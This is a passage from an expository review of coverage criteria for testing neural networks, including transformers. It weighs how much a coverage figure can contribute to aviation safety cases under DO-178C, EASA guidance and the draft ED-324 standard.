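| Boundary coverage | 1.4–6.3% | 0.5–3.9% | 15.5–35.4% |
| Uncertainty alone | 31.0–41.0% | 24.5–43.3% | 55.7–78.3% |

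Each range covers three networks. The paper defines the score as the share of selected images on which the network fails, but the numbers better fit the share of all the pool's failures that the selection included. A random 10,000 of the 88,000 images should include 11.4% of the failures, and random choice scored almost exactly that on the photographs.

When a program ran out of images that raised coverage, it ended up with a smaller suite, and a smaller suite catches fewer failures however well chosen it is. The low scores for structural criteria in the table may reflect their small suites as much as their choice of images. Small suites can't explain scores above random choice, which surprise coverage achieved on five of the six classifiers. Manifold coverage did no better than random choice on the photographs and worse on the digits, but caught more than twice as many failures as random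 choice on all three steering networks.

Ranking by uncertainty caught the most failures on all nine networks, and adding a coverage criterion to the ranking never improved the result. This weakens the case for using coverage to reduce labelling, which the survey by Guo and colleagues describes as one of coverage's main uses, because the uncertainty ranking doesn't need labels either.

Selecting by uncertainty tends to produce a lopsided set of images. On the steering task, suites chosen by manifold coverage matched the training data's spread of steering angles more closely than randomly chosen suites did (agreement of about 0.80 versus 0.64, where the maximum is 1). This matters if the tester wants to estimate the network's overall performance as well as collect its mistakes. Retraining on the selected images gave nearly the same accuracy whichever rule had selected them.

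The main drawback of a criterion that ignores the network under test is that it can't show where that network is weak. It gives a test suite the same score whether the network is excellent or useless. It also depends on another learned model to group similar images. Byun and colleagues' autoencoders had between 13 and 38 million parameters, while the networks they tested all had fewer than one million. An autoencoder may leave out a detail that matters for the task, and it assigns every image to some cell, even one unlike anything in its training data.

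#### Diversity without a grid

Other black-box methods score the differences between tests directly. Robert Feldt and his co-authors' *test set diameter*, which Kim and colleagues describe, uses data compression. Two similar files compressed together take up little more space than one alone, so a program can estimate their difference from compressed sizes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, the 2021 study that found few links between structural coverage and distinct faults, instead uses a standard image network to extract a list of features from each image and measures the volume these lists span. It reports that this volume was a more reliable guide to faults than the coverage criteria were.

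Kim and colleagues point out that a test suite consisting mostly of corner cases would score well on diversity while barely testing normal use.

### Transformers and language models

Most language models now use the *transformer* architecture, which reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). Each layer has an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. A tester must first decide what counts as a neuron in such a network and how to handle a neuron's outputs, since it produces a new one for every token.

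*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts as neurons the outputs of both modules and the values just before each module's final step. It leaves out the query, key and value vectors, which the attention module uses to weight each token. It then averages each neuron's output over a text's tokens. This keeps the list short but hides brief peaks. A neuron that outputs 10 on one token and 0 on the other 99 averages 0.1, so boundary coverage, which checks for extreme outputs, may miss it. testRNN, by contrast, tracks when an LSTM's memory reacts.

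The study tests neuron coverage, three of the DeepGauge criteria, two versions of NLC, and *causal coverage*. Causal coverage uses statistical tests to find which neurons influence which others in the next layer, and measures the share of the network's connections that a test suite reveals. It has a similar aim to the MC/DC-style criteria. The study leaves out SS coverage itself because it requires comparing every pair of tests, or about 12.5 million comparisons for a suite of 5,000. The main results are for BERT, T5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on tasks including judging film reviews, sorting news, translation and summarisation.

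#### Errors against harmless changes

Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They added either 5,000 altered texts that the model misclassified or 5,000 similarly altered texts that it still classified correctly. A typical alteration is a misspelling, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". The altered texts that the model still classified correctly are a control group, which DeepGauge's experiment lacked.

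Errors raised coverage hardly any more than harmless changes did. On the models built like Llama 2, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the errors and by 21.6 points with the harmless texts. On T5, the harmless texts raised it more. Averaged over all criteria and models, errors raised coverage by about 0.3 points more than harmless changes did (the paper gives both 0.28 and 0.32). Most of the differences were statistically significant, but a tester who saw coverage rise could not tell whether the new texts had exposed any errors.

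Causal coverage came closest to separating the two groups. On the models built like Llama 2, it rose by 0.6 points with errors and by 0.1 points with harmless texts, and its advantage was significant on all three kinds of model. These increases are small, and causal coverage never exceeded 4%, so the results need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

#### Variety and guidance

The criteria were much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues measured coverage for 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 divided equally between two classes. On Llama 2, boundary coverage was 31.3%, 32.7% and 45.0%, so adding a second class raised coverage far more than doubling the number of similar texts. Coverage followed the expected order in 30 of 33 cases. This is good evidence because the two larger sets are the same size.

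Ren and colleagues also repeated the ranking of original texts and altered copies from NLC's evaluation. On the classification tasks, basic NLC ranked the originals first on all three models, as its developers would predict, but ranked the two suites of copies in the wrong order on two of the models. Adding the adversarial texts to the originals lowered the basic NLC score on every model, so the fault that Kim and colleagues describe also occurs in practice.

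When the team used criteria based on single neurons to guide test generation, the number of adversarial examples rose only slightly. The paper gives the increase as 3.35% in one passage and 4.56% in another. The team advises weighing this gain against the resources needed to measure coverage in such large models. The results may not apply to current chatbots, because the models date from 2018 to 2023 and the tasks don't include open-ended conversation.

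### Has anyone else confirmed that they predict natural failures?

Before a newer criterion replaces the older ones, independent researchers should find that it picks out failures on inputs that weren't designed to fool the network. Distance-based surprise coverage has come closest to meeting this standard. In tests by Byun and colleagues, who didn't invent it, it found more failures than random selection on five of six classifiers. But their test pools mixed natural and corrupted images, and the scores combine the two. Surprise coverage favours images that differ from the training data, so it may have succeeded by picking out the corrupted ones. Ming Yan and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation. When they used only original images, likelihood-based surprise coverage had almost no relation to the error rate.

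Kim and colleagues and Ren and colleagues have each examined NLC independently, but neither group measured failures on natural inputs. Manifold coverage has the most striking result on realistic data, from the steering networks, but that result comes from its own developers, and their results on photographs were no better than chance. In the same experiment, a ranking by uncertainty that ignores coverage beat both manifold and surprise coverage, so any new criterion should have to beat that baseline.

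## What can a coverage figure contribute to a safety case?

A *safety case*, also called an assurance case, is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers write one to convince somebody who can refuse permission, such as an aviation regulator. A coverage criterion that is poor at finding errors might still be useful here if the regulator could use it to judge how complete the testing had been. Coverage serves this purpose for aviation software, but only because of the steps before and after the measurement.

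### How aviation software uses coverage

American and European regulators accept the DO-178C standard for airborne software. It assigns software to levels according to how serious a failure would be, and the top four run from A (catastrophic) to D (minor). Level A requires MC/DC, level B decision coverage and level C statement coverage. Level D requires no structural coverage.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each one. They then measure coverage to find code that these tests never ran.

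Suppose a requirement says that a warning must sound below 500 feet if the landing gear is up. Engineers test the software above and below 500 feet, with the gear up and down, and every test passes. But the coverage tool reports four lines that never ran, which silence the warning when a maintenance switch is on. There are several possible explanations, and each has its own remedy:

- A requirement mentions the switch, but nobody tested it. The engineers add the test.
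- The aircraft needs the switch, but nobody wrote the requirement. They write it and then test it.
- The lines are left over from an older version. They delete them.
- The lines belong to a mode that this aircraft doesn't use. They show that nothing can activate it in flight.

The requirements-based tests provide the evidence that the software works, and coverage shows what is missing from those tests or from the requirements. Writing a test just to run the four lines would hide the gap, which is why testRNN's developers at first avoided using coverage as a target.

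### Where the argument fails for a trained network

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, compare how US and European regulators approach machine learning. They point out that DO-178C assumes engineers specify a system's behaviour explicitly and can trace it to the implementation. A trained network gets its behaviour from data, so the argument for coverage fails at several steps.

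A network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway might be required to have an error of less than one metre. This requirement applies to the network as a whole and doesn't specify what neuron 14 in the second layer should do, so nobody can derive a test for that neuron from it.

The next problem is deciding when a neuron counts as run. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, as DeepXplore does, that a single test can reach 100% on the usual software coverage measures. To avoid this, neuron coverage counts a neuron only when its output exceeds a threshold, but no requirement gives a reason to prefer 0.75 to 0.2.

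Now suppose that no test activates neuron 14. The tester can't look for a forgotten test, because no requirement mentions the neuron. There may be a missing requirement, perhaps about wet tarmac, but the neuron could also respond to a mixture of shadows, paint and tyre marks that has no name. Deleting the neuron is safe only if no input in service will activate it, which the tests can't show.

Usman and colleagues describe the same choice in their 2022 overview of structural metrics. When their tool shows a neuron that no test has covered, they conclude that either the network doesn't need the neuron and developers can prune it, or the test set hasn't tested it properly. Pruning the neuron and improving the tests resemble two of the remedies for ordinary code, but the coverage report doesn't help the developer choose between them.

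More testing doesn't resolve the question either. A tool like DeepConcolic may find an image that activates neuron 14, but the tester still doesn't know what the neuron is for. If the network gets the new image wrong, the developer may have to retrain it and measure coverage again.

Coverage of ordinary code can also reveal unintended functions, because these often have their own lines of code. In a network, the same neurons can produce both intended and unintended behaviour. VGG16 didn't need a special neuron to mislabel the altered traffic light as lipstick. A test suite can therefore cover every neuron without triggering the unintended behaviour.

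Structural coverage keeps its usual role for the software that loads the weights and runs the network. The aviation standard now in preparation leaves DO-178C unchanged for this software, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It also requires developers to check that the trained network still performs as it should on the aircraft's systems.

### What the developers claim

In the concolic paper, Sun and colleagues call coverage a "proxy metric for the confidence in the safety" of a network. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, by several of the same researchers, explains that high coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, so the network is less likely to contain undetected bugs.

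According to the survey, verification tries to prove that a property holds for a network, or at least to bound the error, but it is too slow for large networks. Testing is faster but offers no such guarantee. Test results are meant to support an assurance case, as they do for other safety-critical systems.

The claim about undetected bugs depends on how good the tests are at exposing them. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a network has a certain serious fault, and d the probability that the test suite would expose the fault if it were there. If the suite finds nothing, the probability that the fault is present becomes

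$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{no failure})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

With p = 0.2 and d = 0.5, this is about 11%. If a suite with higher coverage had a d of 0.6, the figure would be about 9%. Higher coverage can add confidence only by raising d, and the studies that compared coverage with errors found no reliable sign that it does.

The survey also says that techniques for attacking networks can't be used directly for certification, because their results don't provide clear assurance evidence. But the errors DeepConcolic finds are adversarial examples, like those an attack finds. The main difference is that DeepConcolic also produces a coverage figure, so the case for treating its results as assurance evidence depends heavily on that figure.

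### An aircraft-taxiing network

Usman and colleagues, some of whom worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, built a tool called DNNCov that measures six families of structural criteria. They ran it on four image classifiers and on Tiny TaxiNet, which takes an image of only 8 × 16 pixels and estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and its angle to that line. The table gives the coverage that each network's standard test set achieved.

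| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | Tiny TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8% | 59.4% | 67.1% | 14.0% | 52.9% |
| k-multisection, 10 sections | 95.0% | 85.3% | 90.7% | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| SS coverage | 5.8% | 44.2% | 10.6% | 24.7% | 27.6% |
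| VV coverage | 100% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 99.6% | 46.9% |

Usman and colleagues conclude that Tiny TaxiNet's 7,386 test images may not test its behaviour enough. They suggest that the images, which come from a simulator, don't produce enough different neuron values. In their view, a developer can use coverage to judge how far to trust a network's measured accuracy.

This conclusion depends on the criterion. Tiny TaxiNet has the lowest neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, but at 0.75 its coverage is almost four times that of ResNet20. It also has higher SS coverage than three of the four classifiers.

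Its low scores may also have more to do with the network than with the tests. The neuron coverage percentages fit a network with 34 neurons, of which the test set activated 23. With ten sections per neuron, there are 340 sections, and the tests reached 62.4% of them, or 212. If the other 11 neurons stayed at zero throughout, they account for at most 11 of those. The tests then reached at least 201 of the 230 sections in the active neurons, or 87%, which is in line with the LeNet networks. This calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the test set produced a good range of values in the neurons it activated.

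Running the 51,462 training images through the network would show whether any of them activates the 11 silent neurons, but the paper doesn't report this. If some do, the tester could look at what those images have in common and add similar ones to the test set.

The paper defines top-k coverage so that a neuron counts as covered if it is ever among the k most active in its layer, which means raising k can never lower coverage. But Tiny TaxiNet's score falls from 52.1% at k = 10 to 0.6% at k = 1,000. The tool seems to calculate something else, perhaps how many different ranks each neuron reaches. Anyone who relies on such a percentage in a safety case would need to check the code that produced it.

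Usman and colleagues used only digit classifiers, not Tiny TaxiNet, to test whether the metrics respond to variety and errors. Of the 14 metrics, counting different settings separately, eleven were highest when the test set contained all ten digits, and ten rose when adversarial images replaced some of the clean ones. Only five rose with images that triggered a backdoor, and neuron coverage and the MC/DC-style criteria did not. The main comparison rescales each metric by its own range of change, so a metric that rises by a hundredth of a point can look as responsive as one that rises by 20 points.

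They conclude that many structural metrics don't respond to variety or to a test suite's ability to find defects. They still expect structural criteria to have a better chance than others of entering certification procedures, because these criteria are popular and resemble established software metrics. Neither advantage makes up for the missing link to requirements.

### Four ways to use the figure

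#### Deciding when to stop testing

A coverage percentage is hard to use as a stopping rule for testing because neural networks tend to reach full coverage either too early or never. On LeNet-5, a tenth of the test set achieved the same neuron coverage as the whole set. Stopping there would have left out 9,000 images, which Usman and colleagues consider useful because they produce other neuron values. On Tiny TaxiNet, coverage was still below 100% after all 7,386 images.

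DNNCov also counts how many tests cover each item, since activating a neuron once may not be enough to expose a weakness. These counts give more information than coverage alone, but the tester still has to decide how many tests per item are enough.

Under DO-178C, engineers can stop testing once they have tested every requirement and explained every gap in coverage. A neural network instead needs a stopping rule based on its task. For example, the tester could require a minimum number of images for each combination of weather, time of day and runway type, and enough images in total to support the failure rate claimed in the safety case.

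#### Guiding a test generator

A generator that aims for coverage can find real errors, which are worth fixing however they are found. It is less clear whether the coverage target helps to find them, since it helped slightly in testRNN's experiments but hindered the attacks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tried.

In a safety case, this kind of testing belongs with debugging. The developer can list the errors the tool found and show what they did about each one. Finding no errors means little unless the developer can show that the tool does find faults when they are there, for example by running it on copies of the network with deliberately introduced faults. People should also check that the generated inputs could occur in service.

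#### Pointing to untested behaviour

Coverage has its best claim here, because it can warn that a ReLU neuron has stayed off in every test. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, a tester can even calculate whether any image could turn it on. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its highest possible sum is

$$u_{\max}=b+\sum_h \max(w_h,0)$$

Suppose the neuron reads three pixels with weights of 0.3, −0.8 and 0.2, and its bias is −0.6. The highest possible sum is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.1, so no image can activate the neuron and deleting it can't change any answer. With a bias of −0.4, the highest sum would be 0.1, so some image could activate the neuron, though perhaps not one that a camera would produce. Later layers are harder to check because the tester also has to consider which earlier neurons are on, but a solver could probably manage this for a network with only 34 neurons.

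This calculation separates neurons that can never activate from neurons that the tests have missed, which provides part of the diagnosis that DO-178C relies on. Like the warning, it works only with a threshold of zero.

Low boundary coverage can also be informative. Usman and colleagues take the low boundary scores in their table to mean that the test sets closely resemble the training sets. High accuracy on such tests is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. For stronger evidence, the developer would have to collect images from those conditions, such as snow or a low sun, and measure the errors on them.

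#### Claiming a failure probability

Coverage can't support a claim about how often a network will fail. Suppose its operating conditions fall into several groups, where w_i is the share of time that the system spends in group i and q_i is the failure rate there. The overall failure rate is

$$q=\sum_i w_i\,q_i$$

For example, a taxiing network might see clear weather 90% of the time, rain 9% and a low sun 1%, and fail in 0.1%, 1% and 20% of those cases respectively. Its overall failure rate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.38%, and more than half of that comes from the rarest condition. A coverage figure would show at most that the test suite included each condition. It would not show how often each condition occurs or how often the network fails in it. When inputs are grouped by neuron values instead, nobody knows how often each group occurs.

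The usual evidence is a random sample from expected operation. If n independent tests all pass, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below q when

$$(1-q)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad n\ge\frac{3}{q}$$

Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes 2,995 tests without a failure. If Tiny TaxiNet's 7,386 test images were such a sample and the network passed on all of them, they would show a failure rate below about one in 2,500. But successive frames from the same taxi run look much alike, so they aren't independent, and a simulator may not reproduce real conditions in the right proportions.

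This method can't practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Aviation's usual target for catastrophic system failures is one per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that would take about three billion hours without a failure. For failures classed as major, the target is one per 100,000 hours, which would still take about 300,000. Developers therefore also rely on safeguards around the network. *Run-time assurance*, for instance, uses a monitor that hands control to a simpler, trusted system when the network leaves its safe limits. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses run-time assurance among other methods.

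Hidden neurons can help estimate the failure rate in another way. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, from the group that called structural coverage misleading, uses them to choose a small sample that represents the operational data, so that people label only that sample. This method tries to match the neuron values that occur in operation, whereas a coverage criterion counts the values reached, however rare they are.

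### What regulators and standards ask for

#### Europe's aviation regulator

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its approach on *learning assurance*, which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Its guidance for machine learning, Concept Paper Issue 2, dates from March 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it asks developers to

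- choose performance measures and check them on independent data that reflect operation;
- give quantifiable bounds on how well the model will perform on new inputs;
- show that small changes and abnormal conditions don't cause failures;
- check that the data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled;
- document how they produced each version of the model.

None of the objectives they describe requires a neuron coverage figure. EASA's (2026) summary of its approach, written for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, doesn't mention one either. It suggests asking whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", so "covers" here refers to operating conditions.

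The guidance is still changing. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that work with little or no human involvement. In November 2025, EASA had also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on these closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. A second proposal is to follow.

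#### The joint aviation standard

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing ED-324, also known as ARP6983, which is meant to become the common standard for machine learning in aviation. Their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a "performance-based approach" with requirements for performance, data quality and the development process. It doesn't mention neuron coverage, though a short summary could leave out such a detail.

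The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled data before deployment and don't change afterwards. It applies up to level C, and EASA likewise says it will initially refuse machine-learning components at levels A and B. DO-178C requires MC/DC only at level A, so even if regulators applied its coverage rules unchanged to networks, the first networks they approve wouldn't need an equivalent of MC/DC.

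The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

#### The American regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working through individual applications before it writes general rules. Its first example is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network is level D software, for which DO-178C does not require structural coverage. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA then agreed with Collins on how this evidence could demonstrate compliance.

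Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about ED-324's emphasis on process and wants more attention to the finished model. It has named six characteristics for developers to address: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and data completeness. Neuron coverage is not one of them, but sensitivity, the change in output when the input changes slightly, is close to what DeepConcolic's Lipschitz search measures. Data completeness means that the data cover the range of valid inputs.

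#### Documents for other industries

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, introduces white-box testing of neural networks and describes neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage among the possible measures. A technical report imposes no requirements, so a developer can leave these measures out without violating it. Most of the evidence against neuron coverage appeared around the same time as the report or later.

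ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI system, control over the datasets, verification and validation, and monitoring in operation, all connected by an assurance argument. AMLAS (University of York, 2021) is guidance for building such an argument for a machine-learning component, from the system's safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. Under either document, developers who include a neuron coverage figure should be ready to explain which safety requirement it supports and why.
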